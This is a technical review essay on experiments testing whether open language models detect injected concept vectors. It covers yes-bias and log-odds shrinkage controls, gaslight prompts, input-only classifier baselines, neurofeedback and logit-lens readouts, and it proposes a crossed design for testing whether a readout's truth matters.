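Yes-bias is a rise in P(yes) regardless of the question. Experimenters check for it by keeping the injection but asking a control question whose answer is plainly "no". Several researchers have done this since late 2025, and in many open models the answers to the control question and the original one moved together.

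### "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Godet tested Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 (22 billion parameters) and smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Godet made a vector by comparing "Hi! How are you?" with the same words in capitals, added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

Without the vector, the models always answered "No". With it, they sometimes answered "Yes", but they also sometimes answered "Yes" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Godet then varied the vector's strength and layer and recorded the yes/no log-odds. For both questions, the log-odds rose with strength in much the same way and followed the same pattern across layers. Random vectors had a similar effect.

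At a strength of about 6, Mistral said "Yes" to the question about thoughts and "No" to the one about arithmetic. This difference in replies isn't enough to show detection, because it can arise even when the vector has exactly the same effect on both questions. If one question starts at −5 and the other at −8, adding 6 to both brings the first to +1, a "Yes", and the second to −2, a "No".

Lindsey had also asked Claude unrelated questions during injections and found no increase in "yes" replies. Godet objects that the study doesn't include the data from these controls. Even with the data, a count of replies could miss a shift towards "yes", as the example shows.

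Godet's explanation is that a model's log-odds of yes average around zero over many questions, so a disturbance unrelated to the question tends to raise a very negative value. But the design may exaggerate this drift, because Godet added the vector at the position where the model forms its answer.

A commenter on the post repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, building the vectors as Lindsey did. With "water", the answers to the two questions shifted together fairly closely, while with "sandwich" they separated. In the larger model, a "logic" vector at strength 2 shifted the answer to the detection question towards "yes" and left the answer to the control question further from "yes" than it started. These are selected examples from a comment, but a uniform bias towards "yes" can't produce the "logic" result.

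The commenter also looked for attention heads that might explain the difference. One head in layer 34 attended more strongly to the injected position when the model reported a thought. It did the same when the model gave the wrong answer to the control question, so its activity doesn't distinguish detection from confusion.

### Whether and where in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made the comparison more systematically on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and added the vector only at that sentence's tokens. They tested ten concepts at eight of the model's 32 layers and at five strengths.

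Without an injection, the log-odds for the detection question were −3.96. Hahami and colleagues corrected for this baseline, so a rise above it counted towards detection even if the model still favoured "NO". By this measure, the strongest injection at the first layer was detected with 97.3% accuracy. The log-odds rose by 3.19 on average, which would still leave them at −0.77.

They then asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" under the same injections. At the same layer and strength, the log-odds rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by −0.01 on average.

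This is a strong null result for yes/no detection in this model. Hahami and colleagues measured log-odds, so an effect too small to change the reply would still have appeared. Injections from layer 8 upwards shifted the log-odds away from "yes" by an average of 0.1 to 0.4 on both kinds of question, although "NO" was already the likelier answer to the detection question.

The same model did much better when the question was where the injection had occurred. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and had it complete a reply that began by saying it had detected a thought. At layer 2 and a strength of 5, it gave the right number 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection:

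| Strengths | Layer of injection | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 83% |
| 2 and 6 | 3 | 73% |
| All pairs tested | 15 to 30 | 47% on average |

Each comparison ran twice with the strengths swapped, so a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help with either task, because "yes" isn't one of the answers.

The model therefore has usable information about the injection, even though its yes/no answer doesn't reflect it. Whether this counts as introspection is less clear. In a five-sentence version with the injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the injected sentence. This extra attention might make the sentence's number more likely without the model representing anything about its own state. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model is using the same general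 mechanisms it uses for ordinary text.

They also used the logit lens on the five-sentence task. The correct number led in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They did not show these readouts to the model.

### Towards zero from either side

A general disturbance could affect yes/no answers in two ways. It could raise the log-odds of "yes" by a similar amount on every question, or it could shrink all log-odds towards zero. Both effects make "yes" more likely on questions where the model starts at "no". On questions where it starts at "yes", shrinkage makes "no" more likely instead.

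*Introspection or entropy?* tested both kinds of question on 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Its main experiment crosses two questions with two conditions. One question is about injected thoughts and the other is a fact such as "Is the Earth flat?", and each appears with and without an injection. The score is the difference between the two shifts in log-odds:

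$$S = \left(L^{\text{inj}}_{\text{detect}} - L^{\text{none}}_{\text{detect}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{inj}}_{\text{fact}} - L^{\text{none}}_{\text{fact}}\right)$$

A positive score means that the injection moved the detection question more. The mean was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Scores for individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. The confidence interval is too narrow to have been calculated by treating the 14 models as the sample, so we can't use it to predict how another model would score.

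The −2.83 looks like evidence that the larger Qwen model is especially bad at detecting injections, but much of it may come from where the questions started. (This is probably Qwen3-32B, not the Qwen2.5-Coder model with the late "yes".)

| Question | Log-odds without injection | Average shift | Shift as a share of the distance to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −2.4 | +0.72 | 30% |
| Factual | −8.9 | +3.55 | 40% |

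If the injection had moved both questions 40% of the way to zero, the detection question would have shifted by 0.96 and the score would have been about −2.6. The model's actual score is only slightly lower. So when the baselines differ, a general disturbance can produce a clearly negative score, which could hide a small real ability to detect injections. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a fairer test because its two baselines were nearly equal, at −25.1 and −25.5. Its score was −0.35, so it showed no sign of detection.

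*Introspection or entropy?* reversed the questions to separate a push towards "yes" from shrinkage of the log-odds. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" If injections favoured "yes", the correct answer to the round-Earth question, which is "yes", should become more certain, whereas shrinkage should make it less certain.

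The results vary between models. In Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, both reversed questions moved towards "no". The movement on the detection question could have been mistaken for introspection if the factual question hadn't moved the same way. In Gemma-1B both moved towards "yes", and in Mistral-123B they moved in opposite directions. The pattern is clearer across individual questions, where values that started strongly positive or negative usually moved towards zero.

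That pattern would also appear if the injection made the answer depend less on the question. In the extreme case, the model would end at the same value whatever it was asked, so each question's shift would equal its starting distance from that value. The post describes this as a rise in entropy, but it measured only the gap between "yes" and "no", not the spread over the whole vocabulary. It says wider tests are still needed.

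### Does shrinkage explain the Qwen results?

The experiments of Vogel and of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included several prompts with different starting points, so their figures allow a rough check of the shrinkage explanation. These are some of the results converted to log-odds:

| Model and prompt | No injection | Injection | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt, "cat" | −6.5 | −5.3 | Towards zero |
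| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, informative document, "cat", better layers | −5.0 | +2.1 | Past zero |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, poetic text, average | −0.1 | −0.8 | Away from zero |
| Llama 3.3 70B, informative document, average | +3.5 | +1.0 | Towards zero |

Shrinkage alone can't move an answer from −5.0 to +2.1. A general push towards "yes" could, but it wouldn't explain why the injection favoured "no" after the poetic text. Changing the sentence about where the injection happened also cut the effect of the same "cat" vector by more than half, and neither explanation accounts for this. A general disturbance may therefore explain some of the effect in the smaller Qwen model, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

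Llama fits the shrinkage explanation much better. Its "yes" answers dropped after the informative document, as we'd expect if the injection made Llama less certain of whatever answer the prompt had favoured. The drop would be strange if Llama had simply failed to detect the injection. With the plain prompt, the injection raised P(yes) by 50.5 percentage points. If P(yes) started close to zero, it ended at around 50%, or log-odds of about zero, as shrinkage would also predict. However, an average over several concepts could hide some answers well above 50% and others well below.

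### Removing the vector before the question

One of the Qwen paper's authors replied in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?* with two arguments based on a difference in method. The post's code adds the vector at every position after the injection point, including while the model answers, whereas the Qwen experiments removed it before the question.

The reply's first claim is that the noise in the post's results almost certainly comes from the active vector. This is plausible, but the reply contains no measurement to support it. Hahami and colleagues also applied the vector only to an earlier sentence, leaving the question and answer unsteered, and still found nearly identical shifts on the two kinds of question. Removing the vector may reduce the general disturbance but not necessarily eliminate it.

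The second argument concerns the name of the concept. An active vector promotes its own word, so a model that has said it detects a thought will tend to name the right one even if it detected nothing. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. Leakage can't happen in the same direct way in the Qwen experiments, so the reply treats the model's correct choices there as major evidence for introspection. But the model might be retrieving the concept as it would any other topic from earlier in the conversation.

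The best way to test for yes-bias would be to ask Qwen unrelated questions after the same cached injection and report the log-odds. A commenter on Godet's post cites Vogel's experiments as a positive result from such controls. Another commenter warns that replications have compared control questions by their probabilities, which can hide a uniform shift in log-odds. Applying the same two shifts to three questions with different starting points shows the problem. The shifts of 1.25 and 5 are those of "cat" without and with the informative document, and the first and third starting points are invented.

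| Question | P(yes) at the start | After a shift of +1.25 | After a shift of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact, starting at −11 | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.25% |
| Detection question, starting at −6.5 | 0.15% | 0.52% | 18% |
| Confusing question, starting at −2 | 12% | 32% | 95% |

A tiny percentage change on "Is the Earth flat?" therefore doesn't rule out yes-bias, and a large change on a confusing question doesn't prove that yes-bias explains the detection result. The fairest control is an unrelated question that starts at about the same log-odds as the detection question. A second control that starts equally far on the "yes" side would help show whether the log-odds are shrinking towards zero rather than drifting towards yes.

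Another control replaces the concept vector with random noise of the same length. If noise raises "yes" just as much, the model is probably responding to disturbance in general. Godet found this in the smaller models, while the commenter who tested Gemma found that concept vectors had a stronger effect than random ones. That difference is hard to interpret, because a vector made from real activations may disturb later layers more than random numbers do. The result would be more convincing if concept vectors had a larger effect than noise on the detection question but not on a matched control question.

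### Detecting something without knowing what

Even if a model detects an injection, it may be unable to identify the injected concept. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this by naming a concept in the question. It told the model that there might be an injected thought about oceans and asked whether the model had detected one. The injected vector was for "oceans" in one condition and for a very different concept, such as "masquerades", in the other.

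None of the 14 models favoured "yes" significantly more when the concepts matched. The post concludes that the models lack both an internal representation of the injected thought and an internal route from that thought to the report. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that could detect a disturbance in its activations but not identify it would also say "yes" equally often in both conditions.

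Lederman and Mahowald argue that large open models can sense that something is unusual without having access to the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, adding controls to separate layers where an injection makes "yes" more likely on any question from layers where it affects the introspection question specifically. Both models detected injections but made up the concept, and "apple" was the most common wrong guess in each. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it. Instead, "apple" looks like a word they tend to guess anyway, which is what we should expect if they only sense that something is unusual.

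An independent researcher's attempt to replicate Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B seems to contradict this at first. It had no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. The main sweep used the concepts "love" and "all caps", one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model, and five strengths. Testing three more layers and a finer range of strengths didn't change the result.

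The replication's null result is mostly compatible with the detection that Lederman and Mahowald report in the same model, because the replication kept Lindsey's strict criterion, which requires a coherent reply that names the right concept. Under that criterion, a model that detected every injection but always guessed "apple" would score zero.

Strength was another obstacle. Below a strength of about 11 for "all caps", and somewhat less for "love", Llama wrote coherent text in which the concept did not appear. Above that, it named the concept but produced strings such as "caps caps caps". It never named the concept in coherent text, so most of the 400 trials used settings at which success was very unlikely.

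If the trials were independent, zero successes in 400 would rule out a true rate above about 0.75%, far below the 20% Lindsey found for the best Claude models. But the trials used only two concepts, and success may depend heavily on the concept. Suppose an injection always worked for a fifth of concepts and never for the others. Two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time, however many times the researcher repeated the trials. Both concepts had worked on Claude, which makes this a little less worrying, but a concept that works in one model may not work in another.

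The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability Lindsey measured depends on Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models, but other explanations remain open. The replication used a version of Llama compressed to 8-bit numbers, which might have affected how it responded to the vectors. As the researcher acknowledged, the strict criterion also can't detect a "yes" that appears in the middle layers but disappears before the output.

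### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt

A model might pass every test so far just by noticing that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with odd internal states also had an injection, so the replies don't show whether the model was reporting on its activations or just had a general sense that something was unusual.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They began the prompt with text such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." and injected nothing. If a model specifically detects changes to its activations, it should distinguish these trials from those with an injection.

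They first allowed only two answers, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials and a fair detection rate on injected ones. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. This answer is understandable, since the model had been told that a researcher might put thoughts in its mind, and the prompt had just told it to be obsessed with something. Neither of the allowed answers could attribute the obsession to the text.

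Singh and colleagues then added that option, which makes the result more informative. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose the activation intervention. Qwen also failed to distinguish the two interventions, but mostly answered that there had been none. Gemma-3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, but it also failed with three.

These failures don't show that the models lack introspection. A person can notice a thought without knowing where it came from, and Singh and colleagues accept that a model might monitor its states without identifying the source of a change. They also think training could probably teach a model to tell the two interventions apart. They conclude that success with two options isn't enough to show that a model detects interventions on its activations.

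Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention in Singh and colleagues' tests, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that its probabilities separated injected from ordinary runs well. The two experiments used different prompts and injected the vectors differently, so they don't directly conflict. If Singh and colleagues' prompt left the probability of "yes" close to zero, a count of the model's replies could easily have missed a shift in that probability.

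The gaslight result suggests that a "yes" after a pasted readout may not mean the model has connected the readout to its earlier states. A table of layers and probabilities is unusual in a conversation, so the model could report an injection because the prompt looks strange or mentions "yes" several times.

### Can the input alone predict the label?

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that give a model information derived from its own activations. In Ji-An and colleagues' design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's internal states, show the model some labelled sentences, and ask it to predict the label of a new one. The model might succeed because it has access to the states behind the labels, or because the labels follow some visible property of the sentences.

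The sentences describe actions that either are or aren't ethical violations. In one version, the researchers train a classifier to find this distinction in the model's activations, and use its output to make the labels. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical categories before training the classifier, so the labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B had predicted the original labels well above chance, but their accuracy on the new labels fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

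The other version takes the labels from the directions along which the states vary most. Here, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' vectors before any layer had acted on them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the language models. The labels were therefore largely predictable from the text, so the models' success doesn't show that they had privileged access, meaning information about their states that the input alone doesn't provide.

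They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. There, the label describes how strongly a model favours its own factual knowledge or a contradictory claim in the prompt. With three possible labels, the results were:

| Model and belief measured | Language model, shown examples | Classifier, given only two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradictory claim | 54% | 55% |
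| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradictory claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifier received the starting vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no other part of the prompt. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relies on simple properties such as how common the names are.

The original successes are no longer strong evidence for privileged access, because a process without such access does equally well. The models may still have access to their activations, and a label based on an arbitrary internal direction may just be hard to learn from a limited number of examples.

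The same concern applies to a lens table. If its contents are predictable from the question, a model can give an answer that agrees with the table without connecting the table to its own computation. A table from another run would help test for this, provided it was equally plausible for the question.

### What a null result rules out

These negative results concern different claims, and some of them leave the basic question of detection open:

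| Claim | Evidence against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The rise in "yes" is specific to the detection question | Matching shifts on factual questions in Godet's models and Llama 3.1 8B | The model may have information about the injection that its "yes" doesn't reflect |
| The model identifies the concept | Mismatched concepts in 14 models; wrong guesses in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | It may detect that something is unusual |
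| The model detects, identifies and reports coherently | No successes in 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B | It may do one of these without the others |
| The report is specific to activations | Confusion between injections and gaslight prompts | It may notice a state without knowing its source |
| Success requires privileged access | Classifiers that see only the input do equally well | The model may have access that the task doesn't require |

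The weight a null result deserves also depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Measuring the logits reveals shifts that a count of replies would miss, but a small set of concepts or prompts is still a limitation. Repeating one prompt on a deterministic model produces the same number, so extra runs add no information.

Results also depend on the layer and strength of the injection. Llama 3.1 8B was good at locating the disturbed sentence when the injection was at layer 2, but an experiment that injected only at layer 20 would have found no such ability. Searching many settings and reporting the best one carries the opposite risk of a false positive, since one setting may look good by chance. The chosen setting then needs to be tested on other concepts, as Vogel's layer range was tested on "bread".

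*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), also published by Eleos AI, reviews a year of injection experiments and reproduces existing designs on a wide range of models. It examines whether models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, and tests how far explanations without introspection can account for the results. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that these other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection but don't settle the matter.

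That conclusion depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection by default, so an ordinary explanation that covers most of the results counts heavily against it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't inspect. Since open models show similar behaviour for other reasons, Shiller argues that researchers with access to the closed models need to show that theirs are different.

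Godet, Hahami and colleagues, *Introspection or entropy?* and Singh and colleagues did not give any model a lens readout of its current run and then repeat the yes/no question, so their null results don't show that such a readout would fail. A pasted table doesn't add a vector to the activations, so it wouldn't cause the kind of disturbance they found. But text can also bias a model towards yes. The experimenter can check for this by putting the same table before an unrelated question that the model is about as likely to answer yes to without the table. If both answers shift towards yes by the same amount, the table has made "yes" more likely in general, even if every number in it is correct.

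## Showing a model a readout of its own computation

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a model answers a yes/no question, is shown its own logit-lens table with no persuasion or instructions, and then answers the same question again. One may still exist in an obscure forum post or in unpublished notes.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come closest to showing a model a readout of its own computation. In one sentence of their plain prompt, they tell the model that a concept has been injected. Their appendix reproduces every prompt, and none includes a measurement of the model. They kept this sentence even when they injected nothing, so it was true in some runs and false in others. To test a readout, researchers would have to vary the text as well as the run.

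Developers could also give an AI agent a tool for querying the internals of the model it runs on, but they usually don't, according to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026). The available evidence therefore comes from experiments that share only part of this design.

### Labels computed from activations

In a neurofeedback experiment, people see a score based on their own brain activity and try to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted this to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. (This is the Ji-An design that Singh and colleagues re-examined. The first author's name is Li Ji-An.)

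The researchers took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They used 600 to choose a direction $w$ in a layer's residual stream and kept the other 600 for the test. To label a sentence, they averaged the layer's states over its tokens, giving $\bar{h}$, and measured how far the average points along that direction:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top \bar{h} \geq \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

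The threshold $\theta$ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label and guessing is right about half the time. The model sees a series of labeled sentences, then a new sentence whose label it has to predict. The prompt describes the label as the "score of the activation of your brain" and asks the model to work out how it is calculated, but doesn't name the direction.

Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It learned fastest when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. Directions chosen only because the activations vary a lot along them were harder to learn, and those with less variation were harder still. A linear classifier with access to all the activations did much better than the model, so the activations held plenty of usable information that the model didn't use in its answers.

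However, Singh and colleagues showed that a classifier can predict many of these labels from the words alone. Models improve with more examples, which shows that a model can learn what an unfamiliar label goes with, but it doesn't have to use its own states to do so.

A model can read "yes 98%" in a lens table straight away, whereas it needs enough examples to learn what one of these labels, such as 1, means. But those examples also show the model how to use the labels, because each one pairs a sentence with the answer. A single lens table doesn't show how a percentage at layer 60 should affect the answer to a question about injected thoughts.

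Li, Xiong and colleagues also asked the models to imitate one of the labels, which required shifting their activations in a particular direction. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. The scores moved in the requested direction in both versions, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence. Showing a model labels derived from its activations can therefore change its later activations, at least when an instruction asks for the change.

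The shift increased up to the layer the labels came from, stayed roughly level after that, and fell sharply at the last layer. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that components in the last layer actively erase it. This resembles the late drop of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the researchers measured a direction related to morality rather than the choice between two answers, so the two drops may have different causes.

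Later designs try to prevent the model from inferring the target from the text. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model has to repeat one fixed sentence on every turn and receives only a score, so it can't work out what the score measures by comparing sentences. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) compares a "subject" model with a separate "writer" model, which chooses sentences and sees the scores they produce in the subject. If the subject can move its own scores further than an equally capable writer can, the visible conversation doesn't explain the difference.

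A lens-table trial could use this comparison by giving the conversation and the table to an outside model, which has no access to the states that the table describes. If the outside model's answer shifts as much as the original model's, there is no reason to think those states helped the original model use the table.

### Examples from the wrong source

The neurofeedback labels were correct, but in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad gave models evidence from the wrong internal state.

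Konrad made vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models, steered each model with each vector, and recorded its answers to questions such as "How do you feel right now?" The model then had to predict, without any steering, what it would answer when steered with a given vector. For example, if the question was about joy, the prompt might first list misleading example answers, each introduced as "My answer", that the model had actually given under anger steering.

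The score, called source pull, compares the words in the prediction with those in the two steered answers:

$$\text{source pull} = \text{overlap with the anger answer} - \text{overlap with the joy answer}$$

Each overlap lies between 0 and 1 and ignores common words and general words for emotions. A positive score means that the prediction was closer to the wrong answer. With four examples, the averages over all pairs of emotions were:

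| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Answers from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Same examples, answers removed | −0.014 | +0.002 | −0.042 |

The wrong examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answer. The shifts were small compared with the scores for answers written under the correct steering, which were about −0.96, −0.75 and −0.90. But even without misleading examples, the models' predictions were barely closer to the correct answer. They could predict very little about how steering would change their answers, so the examples had little accuracy to reduce.

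A single example gave Llama a source pull of +0.142 but left Qwen and Gemma very slightly on the correct side, at −0.002 and −0.010. With eight examples, Qwen and Gemma both reached about +0.11. We therefore can't assume that one table is too little evidence to affect a model, or that a table that affects one model will affect another.

Captions also affected the source pull in some models. In a separate set of runs, Llama's source pull was +0.023 when the examples had no captions, +0.004 when the captions named the emotion the examples really came from, and +0.033 when they falsely named the emotion in the question. Gemma showed a similar pattern, but Qwen didn't.

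Konrad concludes that self-reports can follow whichever evidence the prompt presents as authoritative. That seems right for this task, but the model was not steered when it made its prediction, so it had no joy-steered state to examine. In the lens-table trial, by contrast, the cache still contains the states from the first attempt. The model could in principle use them to reject a table from another run, but Konrad's experiment doesn't test whether it would.

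### Training on readouts

A model would need some information about its own readouts to reject a swapped table on the evidence. Geiping tried to teach models this information directly, with questions such as which word the logit lens ranked third at layer 17 for a given token.

The software computed each correct answer during the same pass in which the model was learning to give it. Stored answers would go out of date because training changes the weights and therefore the readouts. A model trained on outdated answers could only improve by guessing them from the text. To discourage guessing further, Geiping gave less weight to questions that a lookup table could answer with the most common label for the same token, layer and question type.

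The main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. These are some of the results after both stages of training, from three versions of the model that Geiping trained separately on questions about experts, the final output and the logit lens:

| Question about a given token | Lookup table | Trained model |
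|---|---|---|
| Which expert a layer ranked highest | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which word held a given rank in the final output | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Which word held a given rank in the logit lens | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Probability the lens gave to the actual next word | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Entropy of the lens readout | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Layer from which the top word stayed the same | 40.2% | 42.1% |

Training clearly taught the model to report some facts about its computation, but the logit-lens results are weak. The 78.1% is the least impressive figure, since the lookup table did nearly as well. This is presumably because intermediate layers usually give the actual next word almost no probability.

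Geiping also reports 3.7% accuracy for ranked lens words on a harder subset that the lookup table doesn't predict. That subset can't be every question the lookup table got wrong, because the overall accuracy would then be at most about 6%, not 13.9%. Either way, if a trained model scores this low, an untrained one probably can't check a lens table against its own layers.

Geiping also describes an earlier study by Li, Guo and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The study trained explainer models to predict the results of interpretability tools applied to a fixed copy of a model. In two of its three tasks, the explainer received the relevant states in its input, which is more direct help than a printed table of words.

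Training can have a much larger effect on a simpler question. In *OWMI* (Open-Weight Masked Introspection), Ferrara (2026) changed a component inside eight open models on some trials, made a sham change on others, and asked the models whether they had detected a change. Their reports distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance (0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model fine-tuned to report the changes scored close to 1.

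The information was present in the ordinary models too. In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, a linear classifier trained on the activations identified the real interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The null result applies to the yes/no report itself. One model gave the same yes/no answer on every usable trial, but its stated confidence separated real interventions from shams with a score of 0.647.

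Fine-tuning uses many examples with known answers to change the model's weights. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, but they repeatedly show how the labels relate to the task. One unexplained table provides neither kind of practice, so success with training doesn't predict success with a table. Failure with a table also wouldn't show that a model can't learn to use one.

### Would one table be enough?

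Ferrara's classifiers detected information in the activations that didn't reach the models' answers. A lens table can turn some of this kind of information into text, which language models are much better at using. If the table showed "yes" at 98% in the model's own layer 60, the model could use that as evidence for answering "yes", which it might not have been able to do without the table.

How strongly a reading suggests an injection depends on how often the same reading occurs without one. Suppose "yes" exceeds 90% at layer 60 in 95% of injected runs and in 60% of runs without an injection. A reading above 90% should multiply the odds of an injection by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, a shift of only 0.46 in log-odds. Now suppose "yes" exceeds 10% at layer 48 in 40% of injected runs but only 2% of runs without an injection. That reading should multiply the odds by 20, a shift of 3.0, even though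 the percentage in the table may be much lower.

A bare table doesn't include these rates, so even an ideal reader wouldn't know how far to shift. The experimenter could add them, but the model would then get an explanation of how its readouts usually behave as well as a readout. The layer-60 example is also closer to what happens in Qwen, where "yes" rises late in clean runs too, so a small response to the table might be correct.

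The table could also change the answer by priming. It contains the word "yes" several times just before a yes/no question, and models often repeat patterns from their prompts. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) examined how models imitate incorrect examples, and found that the final layers made their answers worse. If the late layers copy "yes" from the table in a similar way, the table could change the answer even if its numbers were false or didn't describe a language model.

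A complete table might have the opposite effect. Its bottom row has to match the model's output, so after a typical Qwen run under the plain prompt, that row gives "no" a probability of more than 99%. A model that takes the table at face value can conclude that it considered "yes" and settled on "no". An experimenter could hide the outcome by ending the table at layer 60, and every remaining number would still be correct. The trial should include both versions, since the choice between them could determine the direction of the effect.

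The model may also not recognize the table as a readout of its own computation. Only the caption identifies it as one, and Geiping's results suggest that the model can't check the caption. If the model treats the table as an example from a paper about some other model, the table has no bearing on its answer.

Even a model that accepts the caption has to connect the table to the question. It has to infer that the percentages rank possible next words after "The answer is", that "yes" there would be a claim to have detected a thought, and that a middle layer favoring "yes" is some evidence that the claim is true. In the Qwen setup, it has to do this while computing one token. The experimenter could let it write out its reasoning first, but the final log-odds would then also depend on what it wrote.

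Finally, the late layers can lower "yes" again at the new position where the model forms its second answer. A pasted table doesn't change the states it describes, unlike the word swaps of Zahedi and colleagues.

A shift in the log-odds seems likely, because even meaningless filler moved Qwen's baseline by about 2 in Vogel's figures. A flip from "no" to "yes" seems much less likely under the plain prompt. A shift alone wouldn't show that the model had used a true fact about itself.

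### A crossed design

To test whether a table's truth matters, the experimenter needs tables that look alike, some describing the current run and some describing another. The experimenter makes one table from an injected run and one from a clean run with the same text, then pastes each table into each run with the same caption and asks the question again.

This gives four combinations. The table is true when it comes from the run it is pasted into, and swapped when it comes from the other one. The log-odds below are invented, with P(yes) in brackets:

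| | Table from the clean run | Table from the injected run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | −5.0 (0.7%), true | −4.0 (1.8%), swapped |
| Injected run | −3.5 (2.9%), swapped | −2.5 (7.6%), true |

Replacing the clean table with the injected one raises the log-odds by 1.0 in both runs, even though the injected table is the true one in the injected run and the swapped one in the clean run. The model responds to the table's contents the same way whether or not they describe its own run.

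The effect of truth is the difference between these two changes. Writing the run first and the table second in each subscript,

$$T = \left(L_{\text{inj,inj}} - L_{\text{inj,clean}}\right) - \left(L_{\text{clean,inj}} - L_{\text{clean,clean}}\right)$$

and here $T = 1.0 - 1.0 = 0$. The injection itself adds 1.5 with either table. The highest value, −2.5, is still well below zero, so the most likely answer is "no" in all four combinations.

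Without the swapped tables, the experimenter would have seen P(yes) rise from 0.7% to 7.6% and might have concluded that the model had recognised its own computation. Comparing probabilities across all four combinations would also mislead, because P(yes) starts higher in the injected run. This entirely explains why the injected table adds 4.7 percentage points in that run and only 1.1 in the clean one, a difference that could be mistaken for a stronger response to the table when it is true.

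Whether the readout is true could also affect the log-odds without changing the most likely answer. If the four log-odds were −5.0 and −4.8 in the clean run, and −3.7 and −1.5 in the injected run, $T$ would be $2.2 - 0.2 = 2.0$, but P(yes) would be at most 18%.

A positive $T$ would be interesting but not conclusive, because an injection disturbs later computation and might make the model more responsive to any table that favours "yes". The experimenter could test this by labelling the same two tables as another model's readouts and repeating all four combinations. If $T$ is still 2.0, it doesn't depend on the tables being labelled as the model's own. It might still depend on some match between the table and the model's states, so it would help to also test a table from a run with a different injected concept.

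The clean and injected tables also have to differ enough. If "yes" is near 95% at layer 60 in both, swapping them changes almost nothing, so $T$ will be close to zero even if the model reads tables well. In Vogel's plots, layers 46 to 52 separated the runs better, but only with strong injections and long prompts. Before running the trial, the experimenter should check that a simple classifier can distinguish the two sets of tables.

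The experimenter also has to choose whether to keep the model's first answer in the conversation. If the original "no" stays, the model may repeat it just to be consistent. Ending the first reply after "The answer is" avoids this but leaves an unfinished reply before the table. Either format could work if all four combinations use the same one, although the two formats may give different results.

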